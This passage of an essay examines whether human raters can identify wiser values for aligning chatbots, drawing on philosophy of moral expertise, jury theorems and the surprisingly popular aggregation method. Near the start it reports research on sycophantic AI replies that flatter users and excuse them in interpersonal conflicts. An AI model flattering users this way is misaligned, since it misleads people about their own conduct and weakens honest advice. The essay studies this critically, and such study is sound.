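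*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University. Meng called sycophancy a predictable result of training models on users' preferences, but doubted that highly rated comments and expert answers show how people respond to one another in real life, where they flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic. The researchers replied that no human baseline is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict, and judgments from online workers gave similar results. They added that participants who saw the AI as more objective were more strongly affected.

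Meng's doubts about the baseline apply to the 49% and not to the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. But the experiments can't prove that flattered participants were mistaken. The judgment that the posters were in the wrong rests only on a Reddit vote, and when participants discussed their own conflicts, no outsider had judged who was right. The experiments do show that people's view of the same events depended heavily on which reply they had read, and that they gave higher marks to the reply that excused them.

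This is a reason to collect moral judgments from people who have nothing at stake. Voters on Reddit readily condemned a stranger, while people who only imagined being that stranger preferred to hear that they were right. Raters in the moral graph trial were judging strangers, which should have helped. However, the software showed them stories about values similar to their own, and it is slightly flattering to read that a narrator grew wiser by adopting a value like yours. It would be worth checking whether raters approved of those stories more often than of stories in which the narrator moved away from such a value.

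### What people mean by "wise"

The word "wiser" might direct raters' attention to something better than polish or flattery, if they share an idea of what it means. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked people to rate various individuals, and themselves, on 19 characteristics and then on wisdom. In every region they studied, the characteristics fell into the same two groups. Reflective orientation includes thinking logically and controlling one's emotions, and socio-emotional awareness includes caring about others and listening to them. Participants rated people who scored high on both as the wisest.

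It is encouraging that people in such different places look for similar things. But these participants were judging people, whose conduct others can observe over many years, while a rater reading a card or a piece of advice has only the words. Signs of reflection and concern are easy to write. "I can see how much your son's happiness matters to you, and there is more than one way to look at this" shows a little of both, and could come before any advice, even terrible advice. Researchers could add a sentence like this to half of the texts in a study and check whether raters judge those texts wiser.

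In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did best on reflective qualities. Its largest leads over the students were on intelligence and rationality, and it only matched them on compassion. It had no instructions to seem wise or to use a particular tone.

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026) suggests how far deliberate imitation can go. People read answers that speakers had given on Question Time, a BBC political debate programme, and answers that a language model had written in the same speakers' names. They rated the imitations as more coherent and more relevant, which isn't surprising, because people speaking live on television ramble. But they also rated the imitations as more authentic, and that judgement can, unusually, be checked, since only one of the two answers was the speaker's own. The difference in authenticity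 ratings was much smaller when people saw both answers side by side, which is a good reason to have raters compare texts directly instead of scoring them one at a time.

People may also overlook real signs of wisdom. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Those replies should have seemed less wise by the standard that Rudnev and colleagues found across 12 countries, yet participants rated them higher. But participants were asked about quality, and someone who enjoys a flattering reply might still admit that the other one was wiser.

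## Can people recognise wisdom they do not have?

Someone who enjoys a flattering reply might admit that a blunter one was wiser, but only if people can recognise better advice than they would have thought of themselves. Philosophers have doubted this since Plato. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the doubt to the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

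### Checking a doctor and checking a moral adviser

Goldman thinks a lay person can sometimes tell which of two rival experts to trust, using five kinds of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only an expert can judge today. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioners can see that one works again after a repair. Once a few experts have proved themselves in this way, they can vouch for others.

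If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it, but Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that moral disputes often have no equivalent test. Suppose the parent in the homework example encourages the boy's curiosity for a year, and he now reads about planets for hours but is failing mathematics. One adviser calls this a success and another calls it a failure. To choose between them, the parent has to decide how much marks matter compared with a love of learning, which was the original question. Outcomes still help where the advisers agree on what would be bad. If the boy were miserable, both would presumably admit that something had gone wrong.

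The other kinds of evidence are weaker without a track record behind them. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only mean that someone is good at debating. He also shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says therefore add nothing to the guru's own opinion. As for credentials, *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. This is weak evidence that the training works, because members of most professions would probably think well of their own training even if it didn't.

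The philosopher Michael Cholbi described a "credentials problem" in which only people who already have moral expertise, and so don't need an expert, can tell whether an expert's advice is correct. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, a lay person might have to know which theory that is before they could recognise an expert.

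Schuster and Kilov describe a practical example of this problem in MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. The ethicist scored how strongly each option in a case bore on four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and said which option was right. The program then worked out a rule that explained these verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so somebody had to choose which ethicist it would learn from.

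Lay people may struggle to choose between experts in science too. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using Goldman's criteria properly takes expertise. For example, agreement among climate scientists is good evidence only if they are independent enough of one another, and judging that takes detailed knowledge of how their field works. Levy thinks the criteria help people who already trust the right sources to extend that trust to new ones, but do little for people who start with the wrong sources. Similarly, raters may be able to recognise a somewhat wiser value if their moral outlook is already fairly sound.

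Even if we could identify moral experts, it might seem odd to defer to them. A patient can sensibly take a pill on a doctor's advice without knowing how it works, but it would be strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a philosopher said so. McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, calls this the puzzle of pure moral deference. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, so it would seem reasonable to take their word. One explanation for the oddness is that we can't tell whom to believe. Another is that we want to understand why something is wrong, because a verdict without reasons is little help with the next case. Raters who compare two values with reasons attached at least have a chance to understand the choice.

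### The argument against the raters

The credentials problem is about choosing people, but a similar argument applies to choosing values:

1. A rater can tell which of two values is wiser only by judging the values directly or by relying on some outside sign, such as outcomes or the reputation of the people who hold them.
2. Judging the values directly takes the very wisdom that one of them has and the other lacks.
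3. Reading the outside signs correctly takes that wisdom too.
4. Many raters don't have it.
5. So many raters can't tell which value is wiser.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a defender of the raters has to deny at least one of them.

Jones and Schroeter (2012), in *Moral expertise*, give a reason to doubt premise 4, that many raters lack the necessary wisdom. They argue that moral expertise typically has many strands, each limited to a particular area, and that sceptics make it look impossible by focusing on overall verdicts about what is right. A night nurse may know a great deal about when reassurance comforts a dying patient and when it feels like a brush-off, without being an authority on euthanasia. The nurse may therefore be wise enough to judge two cards about reassurance, though this helps only if the nurse is given that pair.

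Peter Singer, whom Schuster and Kilov quote, in effect denies premise 3, that reading the outside signs takes wisdom. He argued that people who know moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than people who don't. Anyone can see who has had that training and time. But philosophers with similar training still reach opposite conclusions, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which they see cases affects their judgments too.

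McGrath's work on moral disagreement supports premise 3. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she assumes that we should give equal weight to the opinions of people who are as capable and informed as we are, and that on moral matters this includes everyone. If so, a rater who finds that half of the others disagree should become much less confident. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, replies that on some issues, such as marriage equality and gender equality, one side can reasonably claim to be better placed to judge. This could be true if the other side's case depended on a false factual claim, say about how children fare in certain families. An ordinary rater could check that claim without first settling the moral question.

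### Taylor's reply

Charles Taylor claims in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, a 1989 working paper, that people can recognise a gain without an ultimate standard. He supports this with examples from everyday life and the history of science. His claim amounts to denying premise 2, that judging the values directly requires wisdom the rater lacks.

In one example, Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. He vaguely believes that the family owes him more because he is the eldest, but he has never put this into words. Once he recognises the belief, he rejects it, and his view of how people in a family should treat one another changes. He can know that he has improved without a theory of justice, because he could not keep holding the old belief once he noticed it.

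Taylor thinks this is the most common kind of practical reasoning, and that philosophers overlook it because they look for criteria that both sides must accept and that are enough to settle the dispute. When they can't find any, they conclude that reasoning can't help. Taylor starts instead from what the other person already accepts, or couldn't reject after thinking clearly about it.

He finds similar reasoning in science. Aristotle's followers believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they looked for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon, and never found it. Galileo held that continued motion needs no explanation, which accounted for both the cannonball's flight and the Aristotelians' failure to find a cause. The Aristotelian view offered no similar explanation of problems in Galileo's.

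A rater might recognise a wiser value in the same way, by noticing that it corrects an oversight in a value the rater already holds. Klingefjord and colleagues built this part of Taylor's account into their definition of "wiser". But Taylor claims only that one view improves on another. He doesn't think this makes the better view correct, or that anything has to follow for people who hold a third view.

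Klingefjord and colleagues also use their arrows to rank all the values on one scale, with PageRank. A value can therefore rank below the winner even if no chain of arrows leads from it to the winner. In that case, nobody has judged that the people who hold that value would gain by moving to the winning one, even in steps.

### Does a gain look like one from outside?

According to Taylor, people often cannot recognise a wiser view before they hold it. Pete fully sees his confusion only as he gives it up, because recognising the error and changing his mind are the same event. A rater who still lives by discipline may read the astronomy story and see only someone who got distracted.

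Other people can help, though. Taylor imagines a parent or social worker suggesting to Pete what his confusion might be. If he accepts the suggestion, he changes. A rater might change in the same way while reading a good story, and then answer yes because of that change. But a social worker can talk to Pete and drop a suggestion that doesn't fit him, whereas GPT-4 wrote its stories without knowing whether the rater was confused about anything.

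People can also describe a loss as a gain. Suppose a friend persuades Pete, a year later, that his new patience is only fear of his parents' disapproval, and that he has been ashamed of wanting what he deserves. Pete feels great relief and goes back to screaming. This story also contains a hidden belief, a moment of recognition and a feeling of clarity. Taylor could reply that Pete hasn't removed an error this time. That may be true, but a stranger who reads one paragraph about Pete can't check it.

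Taylor borrows an idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre that could serve as a test. If moving from one view to another is a gain, a story in which someone improves by moving the other way should be less plausible. For example, it is hard to imagine someone who understood Galileo's physics making progress by returning to Aristotle's. The move from discipline to curiosity doesn't obviously pass this test, because the reversed story about piano practice seems about as plausible.

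One could object that both of those stories are invented, while the move to Galileo's physics really happened. This difference matters to Taylor. He imagines defenders of the old and new sciences debating on Mount Olympus before either science has produced results, and thinks neither side would win. The later success of the new science settled the question, because the old science couldn't explain that success. Raters of an invented story are in the same position as the debaters, with no actual results to judge by. Accounts from real people who had moved in each direction would be better evidence, especially if the researchers also asked someone who knew them whether things had improved.

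Even real accounts of such transitions might not be enough to show that one value is wiser. Levy, in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, argues that all the evidence from them is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. People who grew up with strict discipline might find curiosity liberating, while people who grew up without any structure might find discipline liberating. Both groups would describe a gain, even if neither value is wiser for everyone. Taylor doesn't claim to have ruled relativism out. He thinks we have to try arguing in each case and see how far we get, and he accepts that reason may be unable to settle disagreements between people from very different cultures.

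### Who should vote on a pair?

John Stuart Mill proposed a way to choose judges without first knowing the right answer. In *Utilitarianism*, he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that people with experience of both decidedly prefer. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool may prefer a fool's life to that of Socrates, but according to Mill, the fool knows only one side of the question. Mill was comparing pleasures, but his test could also apply to values. It would contradict premise 3, that reading the outside signs takes wisdom, because anyone can find out whether a person has tried both values.

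Under this test, people should vote on discipline and curiosity only if they have lived by each of them at times when they lacked motivation. The 2023 trial did not require this, and its raters had to rely on a story about somebody else's experience. A screening question would be easy to add, but hardly anyone would qualify for some choices. For example, nobody can both end and continue the same pregnancy.

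Researchers could also easily select the wrong people. Suppose 100 people give up discipline for curiosity, and 60 are glad they did while 40 go back. If researchers recruit people who now live by curiosity and once lived by discipline, they will find only the 60 and conclude that the move is nearly always a gain. They need to recruit the 40 as well. Mill knew that some people abandon what he called the higher pleasures after experiencing them, but he thought these people had lost the capacity to enjoy them. If researchers could dismiss the 40 on similar grounds, no vote would ever count against curiosity.

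Taylor thinks Mill's defence of the higher pleasures is incoherent because it relies only on what people happen to prefer. An incurable smoker's desire to smoke doesn't show that the smoker ought to. Some goals, like having a strawberry ice cream after lunch, stop mattering if we stop wanting them. But Taylor argues that if we stopped caring about a moral goal, that would show something was wrong with us. So perhaps Mill's judges should say which value they would be worse people for losing, rather than which they enjoyed more.

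Experience can also be one-sided when a choice affects other people. A manager who has tried both kindness and intimidation may sincerely prefer intimidation, but the manager's staff have experienced both too, and their preference should count.

### When neither value is wiser

The argument so far assumes that one of the two values is wiser. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par".

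Suppose you are choosing between a career as a teacher and one as a musician, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better career. But an extra $500 a year probably wouldn't make teaching better, so they aren't equal. Chang argues that they can still be compared. A dreadful teaching job would clearly be worse than the musical career, and if you improved that job in small steps, it would be odd for one of the steps to make comparison impossible.

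Discipline and curiosity could easily be on a par. If 15 raters had to choose one, and each chose arbitrarily, one value would always get a majority, because 15 is odd. In about 30% of such pairs, at least ten raters would choose the same value, which would look like fairly good agreement. A graph made from these choices would contain an order that doesn't exist among the values.

The 2023 trial let raters answer "not sure" instead of choosing, but they may have done so either because they couldn't tell which value was wiser or because they had thought carefully and decided that neither was. The "parallel concern" option in the earlier account of the trial came closer to Chang's idea. Offering "neither is wiser" as a separate answer would be better still.

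Some philosophers reject parity and explain the same cases by saying that "better" is vague, or that one option is better and we don't know which. Wiser raters might be able to tell which value is better if the problem is ignorance, but they should choose "neither" more often if the values are on a par. When raters have no preference between two cards, researchers could also make one card slightly but clearly better and ask again. If the raters still have no preference, they probably didn't think the original cards were exactly equal.

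### What would make a rater right?

Suppose 12 of 15 raters say that curiosity is wiser. Whether the other three are wrong depends on what makes a moral judgment correct. It is harder to say whether people in the mid-eighteenth century were mistaken to approve of a public execution that Taylor discusses, at which officials tortured a man to death for parricide. Taylor finds it hard to imagine parents in a modern Western society openly taking their children to watch such a thing.

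**If there are moral facts**, everyone at the execution could have been mistaken, and so could all 15 raters. Singh defines this view, moral realism, as the claim that moral statements can be true or false, that some are true, and that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or opinions. We can't check a verdict against the facts directly, but we can look for signs of error. A rater who calls curiosity wiser than discipline after one story, and discipline wiser than curiosity after the reversed story, must be wrong at least once if the context is the same. A verdict that depends on a false belief is also suspect. Taylor points out that people at the time of the execution already thought pain was bad, but believed that a horrible punishment could help undo a horrible crime and restore a moral order built into the universe. Once people had good reason to give up that belief, it could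 no longer justify torture. A consistent and well-informed verdict could still be false.

**If a judgment is correct when people would endorse it on reflection**, the crowd at the execution was wrong if learning more and thinking carefully would have changed its mind. Researchers could look for this kind of error by recording each rater's quick verdict, providing the reversed story and the best objections to both values, and asking again a month later. If only five of the 15 still chose curiosity, at least seven of the original 12 would have changed their minds, and their first answers would probably have been wrong. Deciding how much reflection is enough would be hard, since people can also talk themselves into bad ideas. And if two people reflected equally well and still disagreed, each might be right about what they would endorse, with no single answer for both.

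**If correctness is relative to a community**, the crowd may have been right by the standards of its time. Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that people form value judgments within social practices, as they deal with one another over conflicts of value. A relativist goes further and holds that a judgment can be correct only by a community's standards. A rater is then wrong only when their judgment doesn't fit those standards, which a good survey could often show. Majority votes look most trustworthy on this view, but a majority can still misapply its own principles. Taylor describes how opponents of equality for women had to accept that women are human beings yet justify giving them a lower status, which became harder and harder.

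Another problem with relativism is that reformers may count as wrong until enough people agree with them. Somebody still has to decide which community sets the standard. Schuster and Kilov note that people can have political reasons to accept a decision they think is morally wrong, as they do when their candidate loses a fair election. Such reasons might justify following a vote of Americans on a chatbot for Americans, but people in Lagos and Seoul who use the same chatbot did not get to vote.

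## Can a way of counting answers find the wiser view when most raters miss it?

If only a few raters in the moral graph trial could see which value was wiser, they were outvoted. Majority vote is only one aggregation rule, or procedure for turning many judgments into one verdict. A newer rule is designed for questions that most people get wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for majority vote goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one of two values really is wiser, that each of 101 raters picks it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 raters are right, which has probability

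P = sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 101. If p is 0.6, P is about 0.98, so raters who are only slightly better than a coin make an excellent panel. If p is 0.45, P is only about 0.16, and with 1,001 such raters it falls below one in a thousand. Extra raters therefore help on questions that a typical rater will probably get right, and do harm on questions where wisdom is rare.

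The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct, whatever people think of it. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. It is harmless in the most famous demonstration of crowd wisdom, which Dietrich and List (2026) retell in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. No similar measurement can show which statement of a value such as discipline or curiosity is wiser.

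Errors that raters share can reduce the gain from adding more raters. Suppose raters are still right 60% of the time overall, but their accuracy depends on the pair. On 80% of pairs, GPT-4 has written a fair story, and each rater is right 70% of the time. On the other 20%, the story is misleading, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. A panel of 101 gets nearly all the fair pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 80% of the time instead of 98%, and even a million raters would do no better.

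A large panel may do no better than the average rater. If the fair stories cover only 60% of pairs, and raters are right 80% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the rest, the average rater is again right 60% of the time, and so is the panel of 101. A panel of five would do slightly better, at 63%, because its majority is sometimes right by chance on pairs that most raters get wrong. Some jury theorems conclude that a small group is best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*.

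Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two main premises, independence and competence, are in tension. For example, raters who have read the same story may well be independent in their remaining errors, but we can't assume that each is right more than half the time, because the story may be one of the misleading ones. They think the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

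Majorities can also contradict themselves. Dietrich and List give an example about climate forecasts, which carries over easily to the boy who won't do his homework:

| | He needs structure | If he needs structure, discipline is wiser here | Discipline is wiser here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

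Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts two claims and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who asked raters for reasons as well as verdicts could get reasons that support the wrong card. The same effect can put a loop in a moral graph even if no rater is confused. If one rater ranks three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

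### Does it help to talk first?

Discussion might give a wiser minority a chance to explain its view, which it can't do when raters vote separately. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied discussion at live events in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in the other. Participants heard four moral scenarios, including one about ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks. They rated how acceptable each action was from 0 to 10 and how confident they were. Then, in groups of three, they had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a number, or to write an X if they couldn't. Afterward, each person gave a private rating again.

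Groups agreed more often when their members started close together, and also when the person with the middle rating was confident. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays". The person in the middle had more influence on the group's number than either of the others, which suggests that groups agreed because the middle person brought the other two together. Discussion made groups' average ratings more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%.

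None of this measures whether the groups became wiser. Suppose three people rate an action at 0, 5 and 10, and the one in the middle talks the others into 5. This could happen whether the right answer was 0, 5 or 10. In a society divided over slavery, a skilled mediator might have got many groups to agree that slavery was acceptable in some cases. People might do better with an hour and some evidence than with two minutes, but agreement would still show only that they had found a number they could all accept.

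Discussion can also push verdicts in a particular direction. Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, found that groups that had to reach a consensus on moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than individuals did. They were more willing to accept harm to a few people for the sake of a greater number. Many people would not share a utilitarian's view that this is progress. Keshmirian states that the thesis is about what people find acceptable, not about what is right.

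### The surprisingly popular method

If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most of those who say yes probably know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state, while those who say no probably know about Harrisburg. A majority vote therefore picks the answer given by the people with less information.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to answer a yes-or-no question and to predict what percentage of others will say yes. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. In their data, people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who said no expected to be outnumbered, so both groups predicted a lot of yes votes. Fewer people said yes than predicted,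 so the rule picked "no", which was correct.

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. Suppose 90% of people would say yes in the first world and 60% in the second. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of how many will say yes fall between 60% and 90%. In the actual world only 60% say yes, which is below nearly every prediction.

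The general argument is short. Let a be the share of people who vote for the correct answer in the actual world, and b the share who would vote for that same answer if it were wrong. If a vote for an answer is at least some evidence for it, a is larger than b. Someone who gives the actual world a probability of q will predict that the correct answer gets a share of

qa + (1 − q)b

This prediction is never more than a, and it is less than a for anyone who isn't certain. The average prediction is therefore below a, so the correct answer gets more votes than predicted even if a is well under 50%. In the Philadelphia example, a is 40% and b is 10%.

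Like the surprisingly popular method, PageRank can let a few votes outweigh many, but it does so by following arrows from one card to the next rather than by using what raters know about one another. Prelec told MIT that the surprisingly popular method works when the crowd has enough information to determine the correct answer.

### Why confidence can't do the same job

Prelec and colleagues show that giving more weight to the votes of people who say they are confident, which might seem simpler, can fail even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, and choose numbers that give both questions the same pattern of votes and confidence.

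| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Probability of yes, from what everyone knows | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

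The confidence figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Someone who says yes to Philadelphia starts from a probability of 7/12 (58%) and treats their own leaning as evidence:

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

The votes and confidence are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only those must give the same answer twice and get one wrong. Weighting votes by confidence gives yes both times, and siding with the more confident group gives no both times. The surprisingly popular method gets both right because it also uses people's predictions of the vote, which differ between the questions. Yes got fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia (67% against 81%), so the method picks no, and more than predicted for Columbia (67% against 42%), so it picks yes.

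Weighting answers by confidence would be especially risky for moral questions. In the study by Navajas and colleagues, people with extreme ratings were typically more confident than people with moderate ones, so this method would have given both extremes more weight without any evidence that either was right.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, asking participants to judge statements about state capitals and general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions, and the prices of 20th-century artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On items where participants were also asked how confident they were, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence.

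The gains depended heavily on the subject. The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals. These questions suited it well because each one named the state's largest city, which is easy to mistake for the capital. On general knowledge, it cut errors by only 14%. For 81% of those items, the average prediction of how others would answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When everybody predicts an even split, the method gives the same answer as a majority vote.

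The art study is the most suggestive for moral questions. Gallery professionals and graduate students judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority said yes only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that most art is cheap and sensibly leaned towards a low price. A vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, so hardly any expensive work could win a majority. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

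Raters of moral advice may have a similar bias. Most strange advice is bad, so raters are reasonable to suspect it, but a majority of suspicious raters would almost never choose the rare strange advice that is wise. Requiring fewer votes than a majority could help, provided that strange advice gets more votes when it is good.

### Weaker results for predictions

In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method by asking people to predict football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

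| Event | Whose predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections | People who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball | A group made up mostly of keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

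These differences are small. Among the football experts, the method's advantage is two and a half games out of 216 (a tie counts as half a game). Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three studies. This is understandable, because even a keen fan doesn't know who will win the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

The method worked best with people who had scored well on a quiz and badly with people who only said they were experts. This is a problem for moral questions because a developer can't easily give raters a wisdom quiz. Someone would first have to decide the right answers, and the obvious alternative is to let raters assess themselves.

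### Rankings and panels of AI models

A moral graph ranks many values, but the original method picks one answer to one question. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to rankings in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* and found that even a little information about people's predictions helped.

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) then provided a much larger dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 people. Participants saw only four or five items at a time, and the researchers combined their answers into a ranking of 36 or 50 items. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. In one version, participants picked their top three of five items and predicted how others would rank all five. Adding the predictions raised tau from 0.41 to 0.92 under one common voting rule, and from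 0.08 to 0.85 under another.

This is an impressive improvement, and the researchers suggest that their data could help train reward models, which learn what outputs people prefer from human comparisons. But participants ranked countries by population, films by box office earnings and paintings by auction price, all of which somebody can look up. Even for questions like these, nobody yet fully understands when the ranking version finds the truth, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) acknowledges.

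The surprisingly popular method can also do worse than a simple majority vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied panels of language models, using the correlations between the models' answers in place of explicit predictions. In a simulation with four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority vote was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 80%. Ai and colleagues explain that the method corrects errors that a crowd shares, and that strong models share fewer errors. Their own inverted version reached 90%. It also predicted the preferred answer in UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chatbots, slightly more often than majority vote did (73.3% against 72.2%), though matching a recorded preference doesn't show that the preferred answer is wiser.

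### A moral pair that suits the method

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to support a friend whose daughter died last year. One card, "Gentle Distraction", lists chances for the friend to laugh and think about something else. Another, "Saying Her Name", lists chances to talk about the daughter. Suppose "Saying Her Name" is wiser here because most bereaved parents want to talk about their child. Suppose also that only 45% of raters choose it, many of them because they have lost someone themselves.

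Suppose also that only 15% of raters would choose "Saying Her Name" if most bereaved parents preferred distraction. Raters know both percentages, and before they consult their own experience they consider the two possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, those who choose "Saying Her Name" should be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% sure that most bereaved parents want to talk. Those who choose "Gentle Distraction" should think this 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.85) = 39% likely.

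Raters who choose "Saying Her Name" will predict that it gets 0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 15% = 37.5% of the votes. By the same calculation, the others will predict about 27%. The average prediction is about 32%. The card gets 45%, more than predicted, so the surprisingly popular method selects it, while a majority vote selects "Gentle Distraction".

The method would also be right if the facts were reversed. "Saying Her Name" would then get 15% of the votes, below the average prediction of 28%, so it would lose.

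The method doesn't need a large crowd. With 15 ideal raters, "Saying Her Name" would need only five votes to get more than expected. The method would find the right answer 88% of the time if bereaved parents want to talk, and 94% of the time if they don't. Majority vote would be right only 35% of the time if they want to talk, but nearly always if they don't.

### A repugnant view with 20% support

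Suppose one card says ChatGPT should care less about the problems of people from a certain ethnic minority, and the other says it should care about everyone equally. The first card gets 20% of the votes, though raters had predicted 10% on average, and the second gets 80%, though they had predicted 90%. The surprisingly popular method selects the racist card because it got more votes than predicted.

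The raters have learned only that racism is more common than they thought. They may have underestimated it because racists often hide their views. Some wise views are also unpopular to express, such as an employee's belief that a respected boss is cheating customers. The method gives both kinds of hidden opinion the same advantage.

McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, considers a similar problem, the "crazy, secret sect objection". A sect's leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. If everyone on Earth were surveyed, the members would say that it will, and since nobody else knows about the sect, their answer would be surprisingly popular. McCoy suggests two explanations. One is that the members have extra information, but it is misleading. The other is that people inside and outside the sect don't share an accurate picture of how common such beliefs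 would be in each possible world, although the model requires them to.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can also overturn a near-unanimous view. If 97% of raters say it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but raters predicted that 99% would, the surprisingly popular answer is that it isn't wrong. A few joke answers or careless clicks would be enough to cause this. The same could happen with a question about the capital of France, but someone would notice that mistake by looking it up. A developer could require a view to get at least, say, 30% of the votes to win. That would block both of these results, but it would also block a wise view with 20% support, and it wouldn't stop a repugnant view with 40% from winning.

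### What separates the two cases

The grief example works because what bereaved parents want is a fact, and the raters have evidence about it. More people choose "Saying Her Name" in the world where it is the better card, because more people there have seen it help. Raters can also predict fairly accurately how the votes would go in each world. In the racism example, 20% of people hold a view because of how they grew up or what they have read. They would probably hold it whether or not it was right, so their number isn't evidence for the view, however surprising that number is.

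If there are moral facts, someone who wants to use the method has to explain how those facts influence votes. It is hard to imagine a world just like ours except that racism is right, let alone say how many racists it would have. This difficulty alone doesn't rule the method out, because people who calculate carefully are more likely to say that 7 × 8 is 56, even though there is no possible world where it is 54. McCoy also applied a version of the method to a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A moral realist would need to show that careful moral thinking leads to moral facts the way careful arithmetic leads to 56.

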